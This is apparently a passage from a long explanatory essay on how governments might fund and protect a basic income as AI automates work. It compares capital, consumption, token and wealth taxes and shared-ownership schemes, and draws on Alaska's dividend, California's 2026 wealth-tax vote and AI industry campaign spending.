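This is true if the variance is measured in dollars. In the earlier example, where each of the five people received $20,000 of oil revenue, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) stays at about $31,600. But the standard deviation falls from 79 to 53 per cent of the average income, and the Gini coefficient falls from 0.50 to 0.33.

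Growiec and colleagues concede in a footnote that the Gini coefficient "will be slightly affected", but in this example it falls by a third. Their formula for inequality also divides each income by the average, so a payment funded with outside money should reduce inequality by their measure too.

Whether a basic income reduces inequality depends on how it is funded. If the government gave five people $20,000 each and taxed each of them $20,000 to pay for it, inequality would not change by any measure. Which measure to use depends on what people want to know. Incomes relative to the average are a better guide to living standards, while gaps in dollars matter more when people compete for land or political influence.

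### Why a fixed payment falls behind

A payment that the law fixes in dollars loses value as prices rise. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) estimated that consumer prices were rising at an unusually fast annual rate of 5.3 per cent. After ten years at that rate, $12,000 would buy what about $7,200 buys now.

The payment would shrink even faster relative to the economy. Suppose it starts at 10 per cent of GDP and the number of adults stays the same:

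| Yearly growth of GDP in dollars | Payment as a share of GDP after ten years |
|---|---|
| 5% | 6.1% |
| 8% | 4.6% |
| 20% | 1.6% |

The growth rate in the second row matches the same estimate's rate for the second quarter of 2026. The rate in the third row would require an AI boom or very high inflation.

Linking the payment to prices preserves what it buys, but the payment does not rise as the economy grows. In the third quarter of 2026, output grew at an annual rate of 3.4 per cent after inflation, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP Price Index* (2026). After a decade of growth at that rate, a price-linked payment would be 28 per cent smaller relative to the economy.

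Growiec and colleagues prefer to link a basic income to capital income. If GDP doubled while the capital share rose from 40 to 80 per cent, a payment linked to GDP would double and one linked to capital income would quadruple.

### Could the government create the money?

Whether Musk's federal cheques could avoid inflation depends on their size. He gave no amount, but a "high" income could plausibly mean $60,000 a year. Paying that to 270 million adults would cost $16.2 trillion a year, about half of current US GDP.

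Cash, bank deposits and similar savings come to roughly $23 trillion in the United States. The equation of exchange is then:

$23 trillion × 1.39 = $32 trillion

If the government created the whole $16.2 trillion each year, the money supply would grow by 70 per cent in the first year. Assuming people spent each dollar as often as before, output would have to grow by 70 per cent to keep prices stable. After ten years there would be eight times as much money as now, so output would have to grow by an average of 23 per cent a year. If output grew by 3.4 per cent a year instead, prices would be nearly six times as high, and $60,000 would buy what about $10,400 buys today.

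Some critics of Musk go too far in the other direction. Colliander describes their objection as the classic one that more money in circulation makes existing dollars worth less, whatever happens to productivity. By the equation, productivity does matter. The amount of new money that leaves prices unchanged is the money supply multiplied by the growth of output:

- At 3.4 per cent growth, it is $0.8 trillion a year, or $2,900 per adult.
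- At 20 per cent growth, it is $4.6 trillion, or $17,000 per adult.

Even these amounts are too generous, since banks also create money when they lend and would have to stop adding to the total.

People may also spend new money slowly. The American money supply grew by about a quarter in the year after the pandemic began, and households at first saved much of the new money. Inflation peaked in mid-2022, at 9.1 per cent, partly because of shortages and energy prices. Slow spending can delay inflation, but a government that increases the money supply by 70 per cent in a year can't count on that delay.

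Inflation would also hurt the wrong people if the aim is to share the gains from AI. When prices rise by 70 per cent, $10,000 in the bank buys 41 per cent less. A shareholder in a chip company still owns the same part of its factories, and anyone who bought shares with a fixed-rate loan benefits.

### Taxes on work and the next generation

As long as most income comes from work, a broad income tax falls mainly on wages. *Universal Basic Income* (2024), by Diego Daruich and Raquel Fernández, models how funding a basic income with such a tax could affect the American economy over several generations. In the model, parents invest in their children's skills, young people choose whether to go to college, and workers can lose their jobs. The government then starts paying households an income around the poverty line.

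The higher taxes needed to fund a basic income reduce the reward for studying and saving. Later generations therefore have fewer skills and less capital, so the government has to raise tax rates again to fund the same payment. Many adults alive when the scheme starts gain from it, especially older workers without a degree, but people born later would be better off without it. A three-year trial can't detect this effect, because the children in it are still at school when it ends.

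Daruich and Fernández model automation as a higher risk of job loss. Basic income then becomes more attractive, particularly as temporary help for people too old to retrain. Their case against a permanent scheme also depends on education continuing to raise earnings. If AI made most skills worthless in the job market, a tax that discouraged people from learning them would do much less economic harm.

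### Could a tax on capital lower wages?

Albrecht argues that workers would end up paying for a tax on capital, even though such a tax seems fairer when machines earn most of the income. If the tax pushes the after-tax return below the minimum savers will accept, they spend their money instead of investing it. Fewer machines get built, the remaining ones have to earn more before tax, and workers produce less and earn lower wages.

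Suppose savers insist on 5 per cent a year after tax and machines lose 10 per cent of their value each year. Without a tax, a machine has to earn 15 per cent of its price. With a 50 per cent tax on profit after depreciation, it has to earn 20 per cent. With an elasticity of substitution of 1 and a capital share of 40 per cent, the long-run result is:

| | Without the tax | With the tax |
|---|---|---|
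| Output | $100 | $82.50 |
| Wages | $60 | $49.50 |
| Tax revenue | 0 | $8.30 |
| Wages plus all the tax revenue | $60 | $57.80 |

A tax on capital leaves workers slightly worse off even if they receive all the revenue. Albrecht adds that the capital stock shrinks more when machines can easily replace workers, the same condition that makes people want to tax capital. A worldwide tax would stop investors from moving abroad, but they could still save less.

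Albrecht's argument depends on savers refusing any lower return. In the model by Moll and colleagues, savers supply more capital only when returns rise, so owners would bear part of the tax. Some profit is also economic rent, such as the income a chipmaker earns from having few competitors. Taxing that rent need not stop an investment that would still be worthwhile after the tax. The argument is a good reason to exempt ordinary investment from a very high tax, but a weaker reason to exempt large monopoly profits.

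Under full automation, there would be hardly any wages left for a capital tax to lower. Trammell and Patel accept that the tax would then damage growth more than it does today, because growth would depend directly on how much people save. They would still tax capital heavily, since people who own none would otherwise have almost no income.

Setting the tax rate would then mean weighing payments to current citizens against payments to later generations. If output grew by 4 per cent a year under a 30 per cent tax and by 5 per cent under a 15 per cent tax, the higher tax would pay citizens twice as much at first, and the lower tax would pay more only after 72 years.

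A consumption tax avoids some of this harm. Trammell and Patel explain that a flat tax on consumption, paid back in equal amounts, does not discourage saving, because people pay the same rate whether they spend now or later. Growiec and colleagues cite work by Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, who think consumption taxes could do most of the redistribution while wages shrink.

A consumption tax takes little from a wealthy person who reinvests nearly all their income. Someone with $100 billion might earn $8 billion a year and spend $100 million. A 25 per cent tax on that spending would cost them $25 million, or 0.3 per cent of their income, and their share of the world's capital could keep growing.

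### Capital that can move

A country that taxes capital when others don't may lose capital to them. Investors seldom move existing factories abroad, but they can build new ones there. Trammell and Patel consider two countries that start with equal amounts of capital. One raises its tax on capital, and all new investment then goes to the other. If capital earns 5 per cent a year, the low-tax country has twice as much capital as the other after about a decade. If capital earns 100 per cent a year, as it might when robots build robots, this takes less than a year.

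Automation also makes it easier to choose a new site, because a robot factory doesn't need skilled workers nearby. Trammell and Patel mention international waters and outer space as places where capital might eventually escape taxation altogether.

Owners can't move land to avoid a tax, and taxing land doesn't reduce its supply. But land and other natural resources account for at most about 5 per cent of income. Even if the American government took all of that income, which no practical tax could do, it would raise about $1.6 trillion a year, less than $6,000 per adult.

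Growiec and colleagues describe a proposal for governments to base each company's tax on its domestic sales, so that moving its data centres abroad would not reduce the bill. A company could still avoid the tax by giving up its American customers, but that would cost it far more than moving a server.

Governments could also tax large inheritances. Trammell and Patel cite research suggesting that about half of what people leave behind is money they had set aside for later years they did not live to see. Taxing it should therefore be less of a deterrent to saving than taxing people while they are alive.

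### Should governments tax chips or AI models?

Several American politicians and executives have proposed a "token tax" on AI use. Tokens here are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, not cryptocurrency. Growiec and colleagues expect a token tax to become less and less useful, but they expect a tax on chips and robots to remain useful.

Their framework has three inputs: physical capital (including chips and robots), human thinking, and AI software. Machines need instructions from people or software, and neither the machines nor the instructions are worth much alone. The software can help people think, replace them in some tasks, or replace them in all. Once it can do every task, people's work no longer limits output. Software is also easy to copy, while each chip has to be built, so hardware becomes the scarce input and its owners receive nearly all the income.

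A simple version of their formula shows the effect. Let the elasticity between hardware and software be 0.5, with software doing all the thinking:

Output = 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ hardware + 0.5 ÷ software)

| Hardware | Software | Output | Hardware's share of income | Revenue from a 20% hardware tax | Revenue from a 20% software tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 50% | 10% of output | 10% of output |
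| 2 | 10 | 3.3 | 83% | 17% of output | 3% of output |
| 4 | 100 | 7.7 | 96% | 19% of output | 1% of output |

Growiec and colleagues think a token tax could reduce income inequality even more than a hardware tax in the short run, because fewer people own AI software than hardware. If some jobs still need people, software's share of income also shrinks in the long run, but workers keep a share.

The prediction requires software to keep growing faster than hardware. Growiec and colleagues list as a baseline assumption that physical capital and the thinking that directs it eventually grow at the same rate. If the two grew at the same rate, software's share of income in this formula would level off instead of disappearing, and a token tax would keep raising money.

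A more immediate problem with a fixed charge per token is that it becomes a heavier tax as token prices fall. Wossnig cites the writer Dave Friedman, who objects that prices have fallen about two-hundredfold a year. If a million tokens sell for $10, a $1 charge on them is a 10 per cent tax. If the price falls to 5 cents, the same charge is a 2,000 per cent tax. AI companies also decide how their models split text into tokens, so they could reduce the count without doing less work. Taxing a percentage of revenue would avoid both problems.

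Wossnig instead assumes that the best AI model stays scarce, so its owner keeps charging far more than its costs, while competition drives down the profit on robots and computers. In his model, a country that buys its AI from abroad raises revenue equal to 1.5 per cent of output from a 15 per cent tax on robots' income, and 3.7 per cent from a 10 per cent levy on AI revenue.

Current profits fit the view of Growiec and colleagues better, since Nvidia makes large profits on its chips while the leading independent model developers lose money. That could change if chipmakers faced more competition or one developer pulled far ahead. A country where both kinds of company are based can tax profits in general, so it doesn't have to guess which kind will earn more. Taxing the profits is harder for a country that imports its AI, because the local business can send them abroad as a licence fee and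 deduct the fee from its taxable income.

Governments could also tax hardware by selling permits. Growiec and colleagues discuss a proposal to limit how many robots and chips companies may build, auction the permits, and pay the revenue to citizens. Companies would find it harder to avoid a charge they must pay before building anything, but the limit would also hold back output.

### Wealth taxes in a simulated economy

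An income tax takes part of what a fortune earns, and a wealth tax takes part of the fortune. Wossnig compared them in a simulation with 2,000 people in an economy that gradually automates. These were the Gini coefficients for wealth at the end:

| Policy | Wealth Gini |
|---|---|
| No tax | 0.63 |
| 30% income tax with a basic income | 0.58 |
| 1% yearly wealth tax | 0.19 |
| 2% yearly wealth tax | 0.15 |

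People in the model earn different returns, and those with high returns tend to keep earning them for years. The income tax slows the growth of their fortunes a little, but the wealth tax removes part of every fortune each year. Raising the wealth tax above 2 per cent did not reduce inequality further.

The government takes part of the tax in shares and invests its surpluses, so it gradually becomes the majority owner of the economy's capital. The Gini coefficient of 0.15 covers only what households own. It does not mean that ordinary households end up owning the robots, and it leaves out how much power the state has gained.

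The simulation probably makes wealth taxes look more effective than they would be:

- The government receives shares at their accounting value. A real owner might have to sell shares to pay the tax, which could push the price down, and private companies are hard to value.
- The model's rates are annual and it runs for 600 periods, so the results describe an economy after six centuries of the same policy.
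- People hide very little. By the model's formula, a 2 per cent tax reduces the wealth they declare by only about 1.5 per cent. In Switzerland, Marius Brülhart and colleagues (2022) found that cutting a canton's wealth tax by one percentage point raised declared wealth by at least 43 per cent after six years. Swiss banks don't report their customers' wealth to the tax office, however, so hiding it is easier there than in many countries.

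Wossnig himself warns that the contrast between the two kinds of tax comes partly from how the model generates fortunes. The size of the gap is therefore not a forecast, but the ranking is still plausible because a tax on income does not reduce existing fortunes.

In the simulation, a 15 per cent income tax doesn't raise enough to pay for both the basic income and the government's other spending, so government debt grows without limit.

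### Who controls the asset, and can people sell it?

Citizens could receive the same income from a tax on capital income as from owning capital. If capital earns $100, a 30 per cent tax on those earnings gives citizens $30, the same as if they owned 30 per cent of the capital. Growiec and colleagues favour either universal basic capital or a basic income funded by capital taxes and linked to capital income, because both give people a share of the income that grows fastest.

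They see advantages in ownership. The payment rises with profits without a new law, and the Gini coefficient for wealth falls as well as the one for income. Under a tax, the owners have a reason to hide profits and to lobby for a payment that grows more slowly than the economy. Three schemes would give citizens some kind of ownership:

| Scheme | Who controls the asset | What a citizen can sell |
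|---|---|---|
| Public wealth fund | The government or the fund's managers | Nothing |
| Shares for all | Each citizen, who votes as a shareholder | The shares, unless the law forbids it |
| Universal basic compute | The company that runs the data centre | The right to use computing time |

**A public wealth fund** prevents a poor family from selling its stake in a bad month, even if the family needs the money for an emergency. Paying a basic income of $3.24 trillion a year would require $81 trillion of investments at a yearly payout of 4 per cent, about two and a half times American GDP. Norway's fund, the largest of its kind, held roughly $2 trillion at the end of 2025, or more than $350,000 for each Norwegian. Norway spends part of the return through its government budget and pays no dividend to citizens.

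A large fund spreads income but also concentrates control. Politicians could use its shareholder votes to favour companies in their own districts, or cut the dividend to pay for something else. Trammell and Patel argue that power stays widely spread only if many people are given the capital itself. They write that if the state is going to own everything, it might as well run everything centrally and share the income equally.

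**Shares for all** spread the votes too, as long as people keep them. In 1992, Russia gave every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. People could sell the vouchers, and many did so quickly and cheaply because they needed cash or didn't know what the companies were worth. A few investors bought vouchers in bulk and gained control of valuable companies.

For this reason, Growiec and colleagues say that nobody should be able to transfer or accumulate these holdings. A ban on sales would not be enough if people could borrow against future dividends, because a lender could collect the income for decades. But a strict ban would hurt someone who needs $5,000 for an operation or wants to start a business. One compromise would be to let people sell a small part of their holding each year and to give new shares to every generation.

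**Universal basic compute** would give people the least control. The data centre's owner would still choose the chips, set the prices of other services and decide which uses to forbid. People with no use for their share of the computing power would sell it, so they would in effect receive a cash payment that varied with the price of computing.

A share in one particular set of chips would lose value quickly. Wossnig assumes that AI hardware loses 18 per cent of its value a year, which would leave 14 per cent after ten years. Giving people a fixed percentage of all computing capacity would avoid this, but companies would then have to pay for chips whose output they couldn't sell, which would make the scheme a tax on new data centres.

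## Would the owners of AI pay, and could recipients keep the income?

A tax on capital or a transfer of shares works only if the government can make rich people and companies pay. Some of the earliest supporters of digital cash wanted to take that power away. In *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* (1988), the engineer Timothy May predicted that encryption would completely alter governments' "ability to tax and control economic interactions", and he welcomed the change. Many people now own cryptocurrency for other reasons, such as fear of inflation. But anyone who wants both a universal payment and money the state can't reach has to explain how the state would collect the tax.

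### Cryptocurrency and tax evasion

Norway taxes wealth, so its residents must declare what they own, including cryptocurrency. In *Crypto Tax Evasion* (2024), Tom Meling, Magne Mogstad and Arnstein Vestre compared trading records with tax returns and estimated that 88 per cent of Norwegian crypto holders didn't declare their coins. Evasion was common even among customers of exchanges that gave their data to the tax office. But most evaders owed only about $200 to $1,100 a year each, so pursuing all of them could cost more than it raised.

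Governments have responded by making exchanges report on their customers. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, designed the Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework, under which an exchange records where its customers live and what they trade. It sends these records to the tax office in its own country, which passes them to the countries where the customers live. Nearly 50 jurisdictions, including the United Kingdom and most of the European Union, agreed to start sharing data in 2027. American exchanges have had to report customers' sales since the 2025 tax year. But in April 2025 the United States repealed a rule that would have extended this duty to decentralised exchanges, where software matches the traders and no company holds their coins.

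Suppose a woman has made $500,000 on bitcoin that she keeps in a private wallet. Nobody reports the gain while the coins stay there. To buy a house, she will probably have to sell them for dollars through an exchange, which reports the sale. Tax offices therefore learn about gains mainly when people change cryptocurrency into state money. If employers, shops and house sellers all accepted bitcoin, she would never need to do that. Tax offices would learn about fewer gains as cryptocurrency replaced state money.

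In an economy that used bitcoin, a government could still fund a universal payment by taxing companies and land, which are hard to hide, but personal fortunes would be much harder to tax. Dollar stablecoins threaten tax collection less because their issuers can freeze balances.

### Why people without jobs could lose influence

A government that is able to tax AI companies might lose its reasons to share the money. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make this argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), as do Jan Kulveit and colleagues in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Its main steps are:

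1. Governments depend on people's work. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes bring in more than 80 per cent of American federal revenue, so the government gains when its citizens are healthy, educated and employed.
2. People can refuse to cooperate. If dockers strike, shops run short within weeks, and a ruler who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse.
3. AI could end this dependence. If machines unload the ships, former dockers can stay at home for years without disrupting anything. Tax revenue comes from a few companies, and automated weapons don't refuse orders.
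4. Politicians then have more reason to please those companies than to please the public.
5. If the government cuts the universal payment, the people who live on it have no work to withhold in protest. They still have their votes, but only as long as elections decide who governs.

Kulveit and colleagues stress that nobody has to plan this. Each company and government department replaces people because machines are cheaper or better, and the public's influence shrinks as a side effect. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) groups such a gradual loss of control with forecasts of human extinction or permanent disempowerment. It contrasts these with a milder view in which people keep a place in the economy, perhaps only as consumers and owners of capital.

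Drago and Laine doubt that a basic income would solve the problem, because the public would have to defend the payment after losing its influence. They prefer spreading AI tools that keep people economically useful and strengthening democratic institutions before the change comes.

### Oil states, Norway and pensioners

The "curse" in Drago and Laine's title refers to countries that depend on oil revenue. A government that sells oil needs few taxes, and therefore little consent from taxpayers. The political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But many of them were autocracies before anyone found oil there. In a 2011 study, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil to make a country less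 democratic.

Oil states often pay their citizens, partly to prevent unrest. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of extra spending on housing, wages and benefits. But such payments may lose their value. Iran cut its fuel and bread subsidies in December 2010 and instead gave most of its citizens 455,000 rials a month, then worth about $45. The government left the amount unchanged for more than a decade while prices rose sharply. By early 2022, the payment was worth less than $2 at the market exchange rate.

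Norway shows that a country can have great oil wealth and remain democratic. It had strong courts, free elections and an honest civil service before it found oil in 1969, and its parliament still controls the oil fund. This supports building good institutions early. But the fund covers only about a quarter of government spending. Most of the rest comes from taxes on people who work and spend, so the government still needs its citizens in a way that a fully automated state would not.

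Pensioners are a better counterexample, because most of them can't strike but they still get what they want from government. About three-quarters of American citizens aged 65 and over voted in 2024, compared with fewer than half of those aged 18 to 24. When Congress raised the age for a full Social Security pension in 1983, it spared everyone who had already retired or was close to it. The political scientist Andrea Louise Campbell argued in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that Social Security helped make older Americans politically active by giving them a benefit to defend and the time to defend it. A universal payment could make people of all ages more politically active in the same way.

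Pensioners, though, have the support of workers, who pay for today's pensions and expect to receive their own later. Many workers would also have to support their parents if pensions shrank. The owners of an automated economy would have no such reason to protect a basic income. So the example of pensioners is reassuring about a democracy in which many people have stopped working, but less so if nearly everyone has.

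### How politicians cut Alaska's dividend

Alaska's voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a Permanent Fund. Politicians may spend the fund's earnings but not its principal. The state began paying a dividend from those earnings in 1982, when every eligible resident, including children, got $1,000.

State law contains a formula for the dividend. It takes 21 per cent of the fund's income over five years and pays out half of the result. For example, if the fund earns $4 billion a year and 600,000 people qualify:

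$20 billion × 21% × ½ ÷ 600,000 = $3,500 each

The state followed this formula until oil prices collapsed and caused a large budget deficit. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed half of the money for the dividend, which cut each payment from about $2,050 to $1,022. A state senator and two former senators sued, but Alaska's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the formula doesn't bind the legislature, which has to approve the dividend every year like any other spending.

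Since 2018 the legislature has taken about 5 per cent of the fund's value each year and divided it between the dividend and public services, so a larger dividend leaves less for schools or roads. Walker's successor, Mike Dunleavy, won the 2018 election after promising to restore the full dividend, but legislators refused to pay it. In 2025 residents received $1,000 each, when the old formula would have given them roughly $3,800. Matching the first dividend after inflation would have required about $3,300.

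Alaska could have raised taxes instead of cutting the dividend. It has had no state income tax since 1980 and has no state sales tax. A $1,000 cut in the dividend equals 5% of a $20,000 income but only 0.5% of a $200,000 income. An income tax would have taken more from people with higher incomes, who also tend to have more influence.

Alaska's dividend lost more than two-thirds of its buying power even though almost every voter receives it, most adults there work, and the state has free elections. This happened because the dividend competed with other things that voters wanted, without any plot by the owners of capital. The constitution protected the fund, which was worth more than $80 billion in 2025, but residents' income from it had no protection. A citizen who owned shares outright would have kept the dividends unless the government taxed them away.

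### California's billionaire tax

In November 2026, California voters rejected Proposition 40 by 52.8 to 47.2 per cent, according to Hwang (2026), in *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked*. The measure would have imposed a one-time tax of 5 per cent on the net worth of billionaires, including those with technology fortunes, who lived in the state on 1 January 2026. The healthcare workers' union behind the measure expected it to raise $100 billion. About 90 per cent of the money would have gone to healthcare, and the rest to education and food assistance.

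Opponents spent $378.4 million and supporters raised $33.5 million, Hong (2026) reported in *Silicon Valley's richest outspent supporters more than 10 to one*. Google co-founder Sergey Brin gave about $102 million. If the tax had applied to him, it would have taken almost $12 billion of the $237 billion he had in March, so his contribution would have been worth making even if it reduced the chance of the tax passing by only one percentage point. But $100 billion is about $2,600 for each Californian, so few people had reason to spend much of their own money supporting the tax.

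Some of the opposition to the tax came from the cryptocurrency industry. Chris Larsen, the executive chair of the crypto company Ripple, gave an extra $10 million to the main opposing committee, Fortune (2026) reported in August. Peter Thiel, who once hoped that his payments company PayPal would create a currency outside government control, gave $3 million to another opposing group. But Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who faced a bill of more than $7.7 billion, said he was "perfectly fine" with the tax, according to IBTimes UK's *Billionaire Peter Thiel Offers $3M to Lobbying Group*.

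There were good reasons to oppose the tax besides self-interest. California depends heavily on income tax from rich residents, and Governor Gavin Newsom argued that a state wealth tax would drive them and their businesses away. He said he would support a national minimum tax on billionaires instead. In June the union offered to cut the rate to 2 per cent, but Newsom's office still considered the plan flawed.

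The industry won a second victory when voters narrowly passed Proposition 42, which bans new state taxes on financial assets, business holdings and intellectual property. This victory is harder to explain as an objection to one badly designed tax, because the measure also rules out better-designed wealth taxes. Legislators can't repeal it without another public vote. Billionaires contributed $159 million to the campaign for it, which told voters that it would protect their pensions and retirement accounts, according to Yu, Hwang and Kuang (2026), in *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*. Critics say the measure could also block some taxes on capital gains, Wallace (2026) reported in *Sergey Brin's $102 million helped sink California's billionaire tax*. Congress could still pass a national tax.

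Taxes on high incomes did much better in 2026. Washington's voters upheld a 9.9 per cent tax on household income above $1 million, Colorado's voters raised rates on high earners, and California's voters extended an existing tax on incomes above $371,000, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). But the largest fortunes produce little taxable income, because their owners keep profits inside companies and don't sell their shares. The economist Gabriel Zucman estimates that the richest people in France pay only about 2 per cent in income tax, according to a book review by Carl Rhodes republished by UTS, an Australian university. American voters have therefore mostly approved taxes that narrow differences in income but barely affect the largest fortunes.

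### What the industry's campaign money bought

Crypto and AI groups also spent $250 million on the 2026 congressional elections through super PACs, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

The crypto industry's main network, Fairshake, said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White found that its candidates were already likely to win 74 of those races. They won 10 of 18 closer races, and about half of Fairshake's $154.5 million went to candidates who lost. The industry spent $64 million to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, but he won. Money may still influence members of Congress who fear becoming the next target, though this loss makes the threat less frightening.

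The AI industry spent about $79 million, which is roughly what Anthropic alone earned in revenue every ten hours in the third quarter. It divided into two camps, as Stan (2026) explained in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*:

- **Leading the Future** wants light regulation and a single national law that would override state AI laws. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among the largest donors.
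- **Public First** wants stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave $20 million to a related non-profit, WYSU (2026) reported, on condition that it didn't spend the money on elections.

Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who helped write New York's AI safety law and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost the Democratic primary to a candidate who also campaigned on AI safety. After that, the industry mostly avoided close contests. Shortly before the vote, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 per cent of the industry's direct spending had gone to contested general election races. In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

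The networks fought mainly over safety rules and state laws, so their spending is little direct evidence of who would accept higher taxes. The table compares that spending, and the fight in California, with what the same people have proposed.

| Person or company | Public position on sharing wealth | What they funded or accepted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and its president, Brockman | Public wealth fund, higher taxes on capital | Brockman: Leading the Future |
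| Amodei and Anthropic | Taxes on AI companies if job loss is large and lasting | Public First and a related non-profit |
| Andreessen | Against basic income | Leading the Future |
| Brin | – | Campaign against California's wealth tax |
| Huang | – | Would have accepted California's wealth tax |

Andreessen's spending matches his views. OpenAI's policy paper supports stronger checks on AI, but the company's president pays for campaigns against politicians who draft them.

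### Pledges and offers to pay

All of Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*. Employees have pledged shares worth billions of dollars more, and the company matches their pledges. If the founders together owned 10 per cent of a company worth $1.75 trillion, their pledge would be worth $140 billion. That would be one of the largest gifts in history, but it would fund payments of $1,000 a month to every American adult for only about 16 days.

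The founders also decide when to give and to whom. In 2010 dozens of American billionaires signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise to donate at least half of their wealth. A 2025 review by the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning think tank, found that the 2010 signers who were still billionaires had together become much richer since then. Gifts can do a lot of good, but households can't rely on voluntary pledges for a regular income.

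Anthropic says it is willing to help fund what it proposes, and the taxes on AI companies that Amodei suggests would apply to Anthropic too. In June 2026 the company committed $200 million to research on AI's economic effects and on policies that might help, plus $150 million to a fellowship programme for people early in their careers, according to *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (Huamani, 2026). Axios reported that OpenAI's foundation had already promised $250 million to help workers and communities and to test ways of sharing the gains from AI. These commitments total $600 million, or a little over $2 per American adult. They can pay for useful trials, but a lasting payment needs a law requiring every large AI company to contribute.

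President Trump raised hopes of something much bigger on 10 June, when he told reporters that he would soon meet AI executives to discuss "giving back something to the public" and predicted that "the public will become very rich". He didn't say what the companies would give. If the government took over all of Anthropic at its flotation value and divided it equally, each adult would get about $6,500, which would be useful but wouldn't make anyone rich. A 5 per cent stake in the company, the size under discussion that summer, would be worth about $325 per adult.

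### Are the proposals a distraction?

Some critics think technology companies propose generous benefits to avoid regulation and taxes. In *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, Goldman (2026) quotes Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, who called OpenAI's policy paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". He meant that such enormous reforms won't happen by themselves, so OpenAI loses nothing by talking about them, and the talk can make smaller, achievable rules seem irrelevant. He suggested that the industry use its lobbying money to get the reforms passed.

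The economist Joseph Stiglitz, quoted in Weeks's *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*, adds that technology leaders are "pushing for smaller government", which weakens the state that would have to carry out their plans. Musk, the clearest example, wants the federal government to send everyone a large cheque, but in early 2025 he led a campaign to shrink it. The tax service lost about a quarter of its staff during those months.

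Weeks also worries about dependence. Voters can change a tax-funded payment, but a company that hands out computing capacity sets its own terms. Workers also depend on companies for their wages, but they can threaten to leave for another employer. Someone who receives a free benefit from one of a few AI companies has no such leverage. This criticism applies most to universal basic compute, and much less to a legally protected public wealth fund.

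OpenAI has an interest in the outcome, as its critics say, but that doesn't make its ideas bad. A tax on AI profits would raise the same amount of money whoever suggested it. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, told Goldman that OpenAI's paper deserves to be taken seriously, as long as the company doesn't get to settle the discussion it started. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who has accused OpenAI of intimidating its critics, praised some of the paper's ideas on auditing and reporting incidents.

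People can also be sincere and self-interested at once. Kahn describes Amodei's January 2026 essay as both a passionate call to action and a long marketing message, because its warnings suit a company that sells itself on safety. Motives matter mainly for predicting what leaders will do when a proposal starts to cost them money. Support for a specific bill and tax rate would be much better evidence of that than an essay or a list of options.

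Amodei appeals to other billionaires' self-interest, warning that if they refuse a well-designed tax, "they'll inevitably get a bad version designed by a mob". California's vote is evidence, so far, that this isn't inevitable. Billionaires there defeated a tax that even many Democrats considered badly designed, and made the next one harder to pass. The union plans to try again in 2028, and voters' anger may grow if AI takes more jobs.

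Amodei's warning also depends on the public keeping enough power to carry out the threat. If Drago and Laine are right, that power will decline as employers and governments need people less. Workers would therefore have a better chance of winning a lasting share of ownership now than after they lose their jobs.
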